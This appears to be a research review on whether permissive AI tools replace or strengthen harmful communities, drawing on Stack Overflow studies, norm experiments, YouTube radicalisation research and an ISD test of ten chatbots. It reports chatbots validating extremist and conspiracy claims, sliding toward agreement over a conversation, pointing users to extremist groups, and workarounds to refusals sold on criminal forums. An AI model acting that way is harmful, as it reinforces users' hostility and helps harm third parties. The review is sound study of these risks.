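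Sceptics set out the fullest version of their case in May 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, a Cambridge researcher published interviews two months later in which former Boko Haram members described wide use of AI in weapons work, planning and security. The interviews contradict the sceptics' claim that jihadists made little operational use of AI, and their suggestion that jihadists had no need for it. They do not show that AI made new kinds of attack possible, or measure how much it improved the group's abilities. Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026) reports that Graig Klein, a terrorism scholar who studies jihadists' use of AI, still thinks it strengthens existing tactics without creating new forms of terrorism.

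The interviews don't contradict the sceptics' view of recruitment, because the reported findings concern what people did with AI after they had joined. Commanders even learned to use AI in person, from foreign jihadists who trained them in the camps.

Secrecy is also less of a problem for research on public propaganda. Recruitment videos have to reach people to work, whereas questions to a chatbot leave no public trace, so failing to find a surge in such videos is evidence against one. Recruits are much harder to count. If one in a million of the 5.4 million views that ISD recorded had produced a committed member, the videos would have recruited about five people. No audience survey would detect them, but five attackers could do terrible harm. Broekaert and Clarke see little evidence of larger audiences or more recruits, but warn that even a handful of newly motivated supporters could matter.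 A sceptic can reply that older propaganda might have recruited the same five people, and there are no data to settle this.

The case also fits some harmful communities better than others. A terrorist group uses propaganda to get fighters and money, but people who trade sexual images of children want the images themselves, so a shortage of content could well have been an obstacle for them.

Chatbots are a more basic challenge to the sceptical case, because they can provide company as well as content. Subrahmanian suggests that an extremist chatbot could simulate a recruiter, mentor or confidant, validating an isolated person's grievances and keeping him engaged over long periods. If joining depends on relationships, a convincing imitation of one might recruit him where posters would fail. But the chatbot couldn't vouch for him to other members, and if its company satisfies him, he may never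 look for them.

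## The case that permissive tools make groups less necessary

People join harmful communities partly to get material, skills and company that they cannot easily get alone. An AI system that supplied all three in private would remove those reasons to join. On this view, permissive tools could shrink harmful groups, because people who would once have looked for others would use a chatbot instead.

The closest measurements of this effect come from programmers, who also used to ask strangers online for help.

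### What happened to programmers' forums

Volunteers on the website Stack Overflow answer strangers' programming questions. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) used traffic to other popular sites to estimate how many people would have visited Stack Overflow if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022. Actual traffic was about a million visitors a day, or roughly 12%, below that estimate. People also posted fewer questions, and newer users were the most likely to leave. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and found that easy questions on well-documented subjects disappeared first, while harder and more obscure ones persisted.

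Reddit communities that discussed the same programming topics did not detectably shrink. Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to social bonds, which earlier research had found to be stronger on Reddit. They did not measure these bonds, but if their explanation is right, ChatGPT drew people away from a site they used mainly for answers but not from communities where they also had social ties.

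A harmful forum that people visit mainly to collect images or get technical advice should then lose more visitors than one whose members are friends. The comparison may understate the effect, because people who risk prison by joining a criminal forum should find a private alternative more appealing than people who only want to ask a programming question. The data also end in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies have since given general-purpose chatbots memories and adjustable personalities, so chatbots now compete with forums that people visit for company as well as those they visit for help.

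### When the tool refuses

The same reasoning suggests that refusals can create groups. If a system refuses a request, people who still want the output have a reason to find one another, because a workaround that one of them discovers is useful to all. They sometimes sell these workarounds on criminal forums. If the tool is permissive, they have no need to share or buy workarounds.

Trouble with a product can bring its users together. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts from a Reddit community about relationships with AI companions, which had more than 27,000 members. One of the six main themes was coping with updates that changed or removed a companion, and members consoled one another over these decisions, which a company had made without them. The parallel with would-be bad actors is limited, because these members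 were dealing with updates rather than refusals and had nothing illegal to hide.

Refusals may reduce harm even if they create groups. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for something harmful and it refuses them all. If 900 give up and 100 go looking for help, the refusal may have created a group of 100, but it has kept the material from 900 people. It would do more harm than good only if the 100 as a group were more dangerous than all 1,000 would have been acting alone with the material. Nobody knows the real proportions. Some people will neither give up nor look for help, because a user whom one system turns away can simply move to another, as Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) point out in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*. Refusals are therefore likely to bring people together mainly when they can't easily find a permissive alternative.

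### Fewer companions and fewer witnesses

If AI does replace groups, that would be reassuring in one respect, because would-be bad actors would encourage each other less and have fewer chances to plan crimes together. Someone who talks only to a chatbot also adds nothing to the visible support that, in Kuran's model, emboldens others.

How much this weakens a group depends on who leaves. In Granovetter's crowd of 100 people with evenly spaced thresholds, if the person with threshold 1 stays home, only the instigator riots, but if the person with threshold 90 stays home, 90 people still riot. On Stack Overflow, newcomers were the most likely to leave. If newcomers to a harmful group are also its most hesitant members, a chatbot would draw away the people whose absence matters least and leave the committed ones.

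The other conclusion is much less comforting. Groups contain people who may object, lose their nerve or talk to the police, and a person alone with a chatbot meets none of them. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), argues that officials treat AI as an instrument that extremists use, and overlook that it can also be an environment that shapes what a person wants. Varga proposes five ways in which this could happen:

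- **Agreement.** Training makes chatbots inclined to agree with users, whereas friends and relatives push back.
- **Attachment.** Users form emotional bonds with a chatbot, much as an informant does with a trusted handler.
- **Gradual normalisation.** Each conversation starts where the last one ended, so a user may not notice how far his views have moved.
- **Invisibility.** The conversations are private, so nobody around the user can notice them and step in.
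- **A sense of authorship.** A chatbot reflects the user's own language back to him, so he takes the resulting beliefs for his own conclusions. Counsellors then have no outside influence to discredit.

Research supports some of these, such as the tendency to agree, while others are Varga's extensions of older theories. Varga applies them to a handful of attacks in 2025 and 2026, but concedes that in several the attacker used a chatbot mainly for planning. The article cannot show how many people had similar conversations and harmed nobody. Varga also developed a commercial product that monitors conversations with AI, and so has a stake in the problem.

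The claim about invisibility needs qualifying. Varga recounts reports and lawsuits about the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, which killed eight people. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account eight months earlier. According to the lawsuits, several employees recommended contacting the police, but the company's leaders judged the danger not imminent and only closed the account, and the attacker opened another. OpenAI says it would now refer such an account to the police. The company had a fuller record than most informants could provide but did too little with it. By contrast, someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no record with any company.

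### What ten chatbots said to pretend extremists

Whether a lone user meets any dissent depends on how chatbots respond. Dukić and colleagues tested this for ISD in a study funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. They chose six mainstream general-purpose systems (ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama), three companion apps (Character.ai, Replika and Nomi) and one chatbot from a fringe social media company.

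The tests covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject, analysts acted out the study's three phases of radicalisation: priming, in which the user is curious or aggrieved; reinforcement, in which he already holds extreme views; and behavioural escalation, in which he wants to act on them. Two analysts separately held each conversation, starting with the same two prompts and sending up to ten in total. This produced 180 conversations and about 1,800 responses. The analysts classified each response by type, such as rebuttal or validation, and scored its risk from 1 (clearly discouraged harm) to 5 (endorsed or assisted it).

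| Systems | Average risk score | Responses scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose chatbots | 1.5 | 21 of 1,080 |
| Three companion apps | 2.0 | 33 of 540 |
| One fringe chatbot | 4.2 | 162 of 180 |

A system's design mattered far more than the subject or the phase. Mainstream systems averaged 1.8 for priming, 1.6 for reinforcement and 1.7 for escalation, so they were hardly more careful with someone who wanted to act than with someone who was only curious. Their average rose from 1.6 at the first response to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations it rejected extremist claims at first but adopted them by the end. The most common fault in the high-risk responses was validating or introducing a conspiracy theory. None of the systems encouraged violence, and even the fringe chatbot argued against it.

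About half of all the responses opposed what the user had said. Claude, which had the lowest average risk score at 1.1, identified where the conversation was heading and suggested talking to people the user trusted. A lone user may therefore meet more dissent from a mainstream chatbot than in an extremist forum. He would meet much less from Nomi or Replika, which affirmed the user's framing without challenge in 49% and 42% of responses, and almost none from the fringe chatbot. Responses that argued back also scored as less risky than those that changed the subject or refused to go on, so permitting and refusing are not the only options.

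The study tested models and did not measure changes in anyone's beliefs. A score of 4 means an analyst judged that a response could push someone towards harm, but no one observed whether it would. The analysts also probed harder where they found weaknesses, so the proportions do not describe ordinary use. The ten-prompt conversations were short, and the sample included only three companion apps and one fringe chatbot. Most importantly, the tests could not show whether a real user would otherwise have joined a group.

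### The case of Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital.

Chail had discussed his plan with a companion he had created on Replika. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. The judge's sentencing remarks in *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) set out the dates. Chail conceived the plan in early 2021 and applied for police and military jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. Three days later he told the chatbot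 that he was an assassin. On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could.

Dukić and colleagues treat this as a model case, in which a chatbot's affirmation helped turn a private fantasy into a belief that the killing would be moral. The dates do not fit that account well. Hilliard found that Chail had formed the idea and begun preparing before he became psychotic, and Chail already had his weapon when he started using the chatbot. The chatbot may still have strengthened his resolve. Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether he was psychotic both thought the chatbot's support could have encouraged him.

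The chatbot may also have helped to stop Chail. When he said on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered those words in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of them, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

The case is better evidence that a chatbot can take the place of a human confidant than that it can take the place of a group. Chail wrote that he had been lying to nearly everyone except the chatbot, and he told his family he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. A human confidant might have called the police or urged him on. Hilliard describes no accomplice or recruiter, and nothing in the remarks suggests that Chail would have joined a group if Replika had not existed.

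A US lawsuit alleges something closer to radicalisation by a chatbot, without a recruiter or forum. According to The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization*, the family of Jonathan Gavalas claims that Google's Gemini drew him into a delusion and sent him to carry out an attack near Miami's airport. He later took his own life. Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. The article notes that attacks by individuals with a jumble of ideologies had been increasing in the United States for years, so a continued rise in lone attackers would be weak evidence that AI is replacing groups.

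### Private use that leads back to a group

The main objection is that solitary use and group membership may reinforce each other. For example, a chatbot can direct someone to a group. In the ISD study, analysts marked 54 of the 216 high-risk responses as recruitment, meaning that the response pointed the user to fringe or extremist groups or encouraged the user to form one. The fringe chatbot produced 45 of these, and mainstream systems produced the other nine, eight of them in conversations about misogyny.

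Private use can also give people something new to gather around. The members of the Reddit community for AI companions each began with a private conversation, often while using a chatbot for something else. Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes chatbots that adopt mystical personas and users who begin to promote the personas' ideas, including by prompting more chatbots to take them up. In the discussion below the post, Lopez reports recording 115 cases on Reddit, guesses that there are thousands or tens of thousands in all, and mentions similar communities on several other platforms. Many of these cases seem benign, but they show that people who start out alone with a chatbot can go on to find one another. A permissive tool could bring together people with crueller interests in the same way.

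AI may also turn people who only take from a group into contributors. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped Stack Overflow users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT. After its release, those who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and posted more answers. Their answers increasingly resembled AI-written ones, and askers accepted a smaller share of them than before. These users thus needed the community less, and they gained little standing by contributing more.

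### How to tell substitution from reinforcement

To test whether permissive tools make groups less necessary, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they start using a tool, and observe both their private use and their activity in groups. A survey showing that members of harmful groups use chatbots more than other people do would not settle the question, because the people most interested in harmful activity may use both chatbots and groups more.

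*Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) shows what such data could look like. The study followed about 38,000 freelance programmers every quarter from 2019 to 2025. Each programmer had tended to be more sociable in their more productive quarters, but this link weakened by about 44% after mid-2022, as AI coding tools spread. Among the 237 programmers surveyed, the timing of the change matched when each said they had adopted AI. The link to output weakened more for public requests for help than for first contacts with new people, which suggests that AI replaces advice more readily than acquaintance.

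Similar data on harmful communities would let researchers test opposite predictions.

| What to observe | If AI replaces groups | If AI reinforces them |
|---|---|---|
| New members after a permissive tool appears | Fewer | More |
| A user's activity in groups after adopting it | Falls | Rises |
| New members if the tool later starts refusing | More | Fewer |

The comparison needs a control. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected. Researchers could likewise compare communities whose interests a new tool serves with communities whose requests it still refuses. They would have to watch several sites at once, since members who leave one may have moved to another. They should also record what newcomers ask for, because a rise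 in membership after a tool starts refusing could come from people who want the group's old material and company, or from people who want help getting round the refusal.

People who never join a group are the hardest to count. They leave no trace on a forum, and if they use a commercial chatbot, only its operator can see how they use it. Linking the operator's records to forum accounts would intrude on many people who have done nothing wrong. Even a clear fall in membership would not show that harm had fallen, so researchers would also need to know how many offences people committed alone.

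## Does visible content change what people will say in public?

Some people think permissive AI outputs help harmful groups form, and they expect visible content to embolden hidden sympathisers. Sceptics doubt that more content makes much difference. The relevant experiments have mostly used election results, news items and forum comments rather than AI outputs. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn led most of the studies below, with several teams. These studies leave little doubt that what people see can change what they will say in public, but it is much less clear that AI-generated content has the same effect.

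### News about what other people think

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested whether people become more willing to show hostility to immigrants when they learn that such hostility may be more popular than they thought. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area through a survey company. They told half the participants that Donald Trump had won Pittsburgh's metropolitan area in 2016, and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. Both statements were true, but they gave different impressions of local opinion.

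They then offered each participant a dollar to authorise a donation, at no cost to the participant, to an anti-immigration organisation. They promised half of each group anonymity. They told the other half that individual decisions would appear on a website for participants from the area, and hinted that names might too.

| What participants learned | Donated when anonymous | Donated when others might see |
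|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The prospect of an audience deterred about a third of would-be donors who had heard about Clinton's win and none of those who had heard about Trump's. Anonymous donations were almost the same in both groups, so the news seems to have made people who were already hostile to immigrants less afraid to show it, as Kuran's model predicts, without making anyone more hostile.

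The participants' guesses about their neighbours fit this explanation. Those who had heard about Trump's win thought on average that 50.1% of Pittsburgh voters would agree with a strongly anti-immigrant statement, while the other group's average guess was 42.6%. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of perceived support raised visible donations by 2.3 points. They caution that they asked for the guesses after the donation, so people who had just donated may have exaggerated how many others agreed with them.

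We cannot tell from the Pittsburgh figures whether news of Trump's win removed a stigma or news of Clinton's created one. An earlier experiment by the same team suggests the first. According to Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, the experiment began two weeks before the 2016 election with roughly 450 people in eight solidly Trump-leaning states. Participants who had heard nothing about Trump's rising popularity donated less often when they expected a surveyor to see their decision. This gap disappeared among participants the researchers told about his popularity, and also in the week after he won.

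In a second experiment, the team tested how observers treat donors by having 1,830 Democrats each divide $2 between themselves and a stranger who had authorised the donation. They gave an average of 88 cents to someone who had donated publicly in an area they believed Trump had won, and between 78 and 81 cents when the donation was anonymous or they believed Clinton had won the area. In the first case 8% gave nothing, compared with about 20% in the others. Observers were probably more generous in the first case because they could attribute the donation to pressure from neighbours. The difference in money is small, but it came from people who presumably disapproved of the donation. If even opponents punish a view less when they think it is popular, people who hold it have still less reason to keep quiet.

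*Changing Norms Following the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) found something similar for a broader range of prejudices. It surveyed a few hundred Americans about 128 social groups before and after the vote. People's sense of which prejudices were acceptable hardly changed overall, but prejudice against the groups Trump had attacked most during the campaign seemed more acceptable to them after the election. The same had happened in 2016, although both Trump and Clinton voters reported less prejudice of their own that year.

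An election result is much better evidence of public opinion than a meme, because it comes from a secret ballot of a whole population. These experiments show that perceived support matters, but they provide little evidence of how much support people infer from a few posts.

### Two hostile comments out of six

Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, came closer to ordinary online content. They built a German-language discussion forum and paid 180 people three euros each to comment on pictures about feminism, gay and transgender rights, refugees and poverty. Each participant first saw comments that earlier participants had written, in one of four versions:

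- two friendly, two neutral and two hostile comments;
- the same mix without the hostile comments;
- three friendly comments and nothing else;
- a mix that included hostile comments, with replies telling their writers that such remarks were unacceptable.

Participants were significantly less likely to write hateful comments in the second version than in the first, although nobody had told them that anything had been removed. Stricter filtering, which left only friendly comments, did not produce the least hostility. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter conclude that people were probably influenced by what others did rather than by seeing offenders rebuked.

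The study was small, with an average of 45 participants per version, and it measured one session among strangers. It also compared some hostile comments with none, whereas a permissive AI system would usually add more to a place that already has some. A forum that goes from no hostile comments to two may change more than one that goes from 200 to 400. Still, the experiment suggests that even a few hostile comments could matter in quiet places, such as a local discussion group, where anyone with a chatbot could add two in a few seconds.

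### A respectable excuse

Content can also embolden people by giving them social cover, even without making their view look popular. In *Disguising Prejudice* (2020), Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues showed 3,728 Republicans and independents a study claiming that undocumented immigrants in Arizona commit crimes at much higher rates than citizens, a claim many researchers have challenged. The researchers then invited participants to authorise a donation to a group raising money for a wall on the Mexican border. They said they would post each person's decision on a website and publicise it in that person's city.

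All these participants had read the study before deciding whether to donate, but only half expected visitors to the website to know that. That half was 6.3 percentage points more likely to donate, a 13% increase. Persuasion cannot explain the difference, because both halves had read the same study. The effect came mainly from people in liberal areas, who had the most reason to expect disapproval.

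A simplified version of the team's model shows why an excuse works even for people who don't believe it. Suppose 30 people out of 100 dislike immigrants, and the crime study persuades 14 of the other 70 to donate. An observer who has never heard of the study will assume every donor is one of the 30. An observer who has heard of it knows a donor could be any of 44 people, so the chance that the donor dislikes immigrants falls from 100% to 68%, which makes donating safer for the 30.

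Observers did reason in roughly this way. The team asked 3,047 Democrats why another person had donated. When the donor had not seen the study first, the Democrats were 7 percentage points more likely to use words about intolerance and 3 points less likely to use words about gullibility. The excuse made donors look less bigoted but more gullible, which most people would probably prefer.

*Justifying Dissent* (2023), the later journal article by Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, tested the idea with tweets. The participants, nearly all Democrats, had read a newspaper article by a Princeton criminologist and joined a campaign against cutting police budgets. The researchers asked them to schedule a tweet about the campaign. One version said they had seen the article before joining, and the other said after. Across two rounds with 1,058 people, 66% agreed to post the first version and 55% the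 second. The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 508 Republicans and independents who had joined a campaign to deport all illegal Mexican immigrants, with a Fox News clip about crime as the excuse. This time, 64% agreed to post the first version and 47% the second.

The same change of wording made no significant difference to tweets about saving the Amazon rainforest or abolishing daylight saving time, so participants did not simply prefer the word "before". The excuse also reduced punishment slightly. When observers could deny the writer of the police tweet a $1 bonus, 40% did so if the tweet contained the excuse and 47% if it did not. For the deportation tweet, the figures were 74% and 80%. Most observers of that tweet punished its writer either way, so the excuse gave only limited protection. The participants had already joined a campaign, so they were more committed than the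 average sympathiser.

An excuse may work better when its source seems credible. When the researchers removed the criminologist's credentials and the mention of scientific evidence from the police tweet, the effect of the word "before" on people's stated willingness to post fell from 11 points to 5 and was no longer significant. The experiment was too small to establish that the two effects really differ. Bursztyn and colleagues also argue that a source only bigots read gives no cover, because citing it reveals that the person is a bigot. The psychologists White, Crandall and Davis (2022) argue more broadly that almost anything can justify a prejudice if it lets someone express it without punishment or guilt. Both views may be right, since a weak excuse can ease a person's own guilt without convincing other people.

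A permissive chatbot can write a serious-sounding case for nearly any prejudice, and the case can work as an excuse even if the audience doesn't examine it closely. In the police experiments, most observers apparently judged the tweet without reading the linked article. But an argument that a chatbot writes for one user is a poor excuse, because nobody else has heard of it. AI would provide a better excuse by helping a publicist turn one argument into a hundred articles and videos, so that people could plausibly say they had come across it by chance. "A chatbot told me" might also work as an excuse, at least until most people know how readily chatbots agree with their users.

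### What a social network did in Russia

These experiments measured what people would say or sign within minutes of seeing something. In *Social Media and Xenophobia*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) studied VKontakte (VK), Russia's equivalent of Facebook, and looked at behaviour over years, including violence.

Cities where many people use a social network may differ from other cities in many ways, so the team needed a reason for high use that had nothing to do with xenophobia, and found one in VK's origins. Pavel Durov launched the site in 2006 as a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. The students' friends and relatives back home tended to join early, so cities that happened to have sent more of Durov's contemporaries to the university still had more users years later. To account for some cities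 usually sending more students there, the team controlled for how many each had sent several years before and after.

They combined this with records of hate crimes from 2007 to 2015 collected by SOVA, a Russian NGO. In the cities that had voted most heavily for a nationalist party in 2003, before VK existed, a 10% increase in VK use led to 21.7% more hate crimes. Where the party had won very few votes, VK had no effect. The effect was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, as expected if the network helped people find accomplices. The difference between cities fits the threshold model, in which the same influence can lead one group to act but not another.

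To measure what people privately thought, which is hard to find out by asking, the team also ran a list experiment in 2018 with more than 4,000 people in 124 cities. In a list experiment, each person sees a list of statements and says only how many they agree with. A random group gets one extra statement, in this case about feeling annoyance or dislike towards some ethnicities. If the average answer is 2.0 without the extra statement and 2.3 with it, about 30% of people agree with it, and nobody has had to admit it. By this measure, a 10% increase in VK use raised the share of people with hostile attitudes by 9.5%. Kuran's model treats private preferences as fixed, but in Russia they apparently changed over a decade.

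An early version of the study reported that VK had not made people more open about their hostility, while the February 2024 revision reports that it made them less willing to express it. The change is smaller than it sounds. When the researchers asked people directly, VK had no significant effect on the share who admitted hostility. But the share who privately felt it had grown, so a larger proportion of them must have been hiding it. For example, if 30 people in 100 are hostile and 20 admit it, and later 33 are hostile and 20 still admit it, the proportion of hostile people who speak up has fallen from 67% to 61%. The revision's explanation is that social media pushed opinion towards both extremes, so xenophobes also faced more people who strongly condemned them.

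In Russia, violence increased without any detectable increase in open hostility. This fits poorly with a simple version of the case against permissive outputs, in which content first makes people more willing to speak openly and action follows. The finding isn't reassuring, though, because it suggests that a group can recruit accomplices while public opinion appears to hold steady. The study is also better evidence about the effects of connecting people, which VK did, than about the effects of content.

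### Does a machine count as other people?

The Pittsburgh participants learned how real people had voted, and the German participants read what real people had written. A thousand machine-written comments, by contrast, may be one person's work from a single afternoon, and a reader who knows this should learn almost nothing from them about public opinion.

However, the LinkedIn study of AI-altered posts found that readers often can't tell when AI has been used. The German results should apply fairly directly to AI comments that pass as human, because the participants had only the text to judge by. Covert use of AI is therefore the clearest case in which AI content could change what people say in public.

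Labels would weaken this effect but probably not the others. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) cites an experiment by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues whose title states that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects. An argument can be just as good if a machine wrote it, but a comment is evidence of what the neighbours think only if a neighbour wrote it. A label could therefore stop people from counting an AI post as another supporter, but they could still use its argument as an excuse.

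Some evidence suggests that people respond socially even to machines they know are machines. Oda and colleagues review experiments in which people conformed to robots, and others in which social media users picked up the mood and wording of bots' posts. Their own Reddit experiment, with 2,442 posts and comments, gives this idea less support, because receiving an award did not make people more active. When a bot that disclosed it was a bot said it had picked recipients by lottery, they wrote less over the next 12 hours than people who had received nothing. That drop may be due to chance, since the team made many comparisons and did not correct for them. None of the awards concerned a stigmatised opinion, so the experiment does not show whether a bot can make such an opinion seem normal.

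Private conversations with chatbots might also affect what people say in public. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) notes that people prepare their opinions with an imagined audience in mind and may increasingly rehearse them with a chatbot. It adds that little is known about how these rehearsals affect later conversations between people. Rehearsing might lead someone to overestimate how many people will agree with him if the chatbot does, or to keep quiet if it raises objections.

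People can also learn indirectly from AI output what others think and do, and the quality of the output hardly matters. If 5,000 real users like an AI-made cartoon, their likes are evidence of what they think. If a well-known company lets its product make the cartoon, onlookers may infer that respectable people find it acceptable. And when a request is public, as when users of X asked the chatbot Grok for sexualised pictures of women, onlookers can see that someone dared to ask and whether anyone objected.

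### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers already have most of the tools for a direct test. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) arranges 25 participants in a grid, where each reads neighbours' statements and revises their own. The participants can be all human, all AI or a mixture. The method deliberately hides which neighbours are machines and avoids divisive political topics, but a test of norms would have to identify the machines and include such topics.

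A study could repeat the Pittsburgh experiment with a discussion thread in place of the election result. Participants would read a local thread about immigration and then be offered money to donate, either anonymously or in view of their neighbours. Some threads would contain no hostile comments, some would contain hostile comments written by local residents, and some would contain equally hostile comments labelled as AI-generated. In a fourth version, the labelled comments would also have likes from real residents. Comparing donations across the four versions would distinguish between explanations.

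| Result, compared with no hostile comments | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only residents' comments raise visible donations | People do not treat AI output as evidence of opinion |
| Labelled AI comments raise visible but not anonymous donations | AI output makes the view seem safer to express |
| AI comments do so only when residents like them | The likes matter, not the text |
| Anonymous donations rise as well | The comments persuade people |

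The second result could mean that AI comments make hostility look popular, or that they merely give donors an excuse. The researchers could separate these explanations by asking some participants to estimate local support, and by telling only half of the visible donors that their neighbours would know which thread they had read. An excuse should help mainly the donors whose neighbours know about it.

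The test would need many people, because a handful of comments will probably have a smaller effect than a presidential election. With 1,600 participants, the Pittsburgh team could measure a 12-point effect with a standard error of 4.5 points. Measuring an effect half that size with the same relative precision would take four times as many participants, or 6,400 for each comparison between two threads.

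## Does extremist content, lawful or AI-made, bring in recruits?

Someone who authorises a donation or writes a hostile comment has defied a norm but has not joined anything. For extremist content to bring in a recruit, a person has to come across it, pay attention to it, find the people behind it and stay with them. Researchers can measure what people make and post (production), who watches and likes it (engagement), or whether anyone joins who would not have joined anyway (recruitment). Production is the easiest to measure and recruitment the hardest, so claims about recruitment often rest on figures for production or engagement.

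### How viewers reached extremist videos

Before generative AI, much of the worry about online recruitment centred on YouTube. Critics said its recommendations led ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" from mild videos to ever more extreme ones. If they were right, an extremist group needed only to upload its videos, and YouTube would recommend them to people who had never looked for such material.

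*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 to test whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to far-right videos. The study labelled 974 political channels and checked which page each person had visited just before each video. Of the far-right views, 36% came immediately after another YouTube video and 41% came immediately after a visit to a website outside YouTube. Most of the rest followed a search or a visit to the YouTube homepage or a channel's own page. Far-right videos were no more common late in a long session than early in one, although they should have been if each recommendation was more extreme than the last. People who mainly watched far-right channels were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right websites.

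The same records show why engagement is a poor guide to recruitment. Far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, but the number of people watching them fell slightly. Someone who saw only the viewing times might have concluded that the movement was gaining converts.

These records covered only desktop computers, and they showed what people watched but not what YouTube had recommended to them. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded both views and recommendations through a browser extension that 1,181 Americans installed. In the second half of 2020, only 6% of participants watched anything from a channel that experts had classed as extremist, such as white supremacist channels. About 85% of the views of extremist channels came from people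 who subscribed to at least one of them. Participants who had shown more hostility to women in a survey two years earlier spent more time watching these channels.

Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people in this sample, so the study is much stronger evidence of how rare such viewers are than of what they are like.

Chen and colleagues also counted a viewer as going down the rabbit hole only if they followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to that channel or any other of its type. Only 3% of participants did this at least once, and only 1% reached an extremist channel that way. But 1% of American adults would be about two and a half million people, and participants stayed in the study for a median of only 133 days. The percentages also don't show how many came back for a second video.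 The study began after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to promote borderline material less, and Chen and colleagues note that the most susceptible viewers may already have adopted extreme views by then.

What a person watches on YouTube depends on both their tastes and the site's recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) separated the two with automated accounts. For each of 125 real users, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, which gave YouTube the same basis for recommending videos to each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one.

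The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, some accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the list beside the video within about 30 videos, but took longer to fade from the homepage.

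*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) seems to contradict this. The audit also used automated accounts, and it found ideologically biased recommendations both on the homepage and in the up-next list. This finding and the earlier one could both be right. Suppose a man left to himself would pick far-right videos eight times out of ten, and YouTube recommends them five times out of ten. The recommendations are heavily slanted, but he would still watch fewer far-right videos if he followed them.

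Since 2019, most people who watched extremist channels on YouTube seem to have gone looking for them or followed links from elsewhere. In Chen and colleagues' data, nearly half the views of extremist channels came from outside YouTube, and 9% came straight after a visit to an alternative social network, which often has few rules. In such cases, an existing community may have led people to the content rather than the reverse. If this is still the usual pattern, more AI-made videos would mostly give existing sympathisers more to watch.

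This pattern may not be typical of other platforms. YouTube viewers often pick a video from a list, whereas TikTok's main feed picks videos for its users. TikTok began recommending jihadist videos to ISD's accounts after they had watched only five.

### Whether watching changes people

Even if recommendations lead people to extremist videos, the videos recruit nobody unless they change what viewers think or do. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and controlled its recommendations. In their main experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each later video from four recommendations. One group was offered three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other side, while the other group was offered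 two from each side. In another experiment, some participants watched a sequence of increasingly extreme videos.

Across four experiments with 8,883 people, slanted video recommendations changed what participants watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The first video, which the researchers assigned at random, did have a small effect on moderates' attitudes.

This is good evidence that a short session of slanted videos doesn't radicalise large numbers of people, but much weaker evidence about recruitment to violent groups. The videos were about ordinary political issues, each session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. Recruiters are mainly interested in such groups. If a video turned one viewer in 10,000 into a committed extremist, an experiment with 8,883 people would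 probably include at most one, too few to detect.

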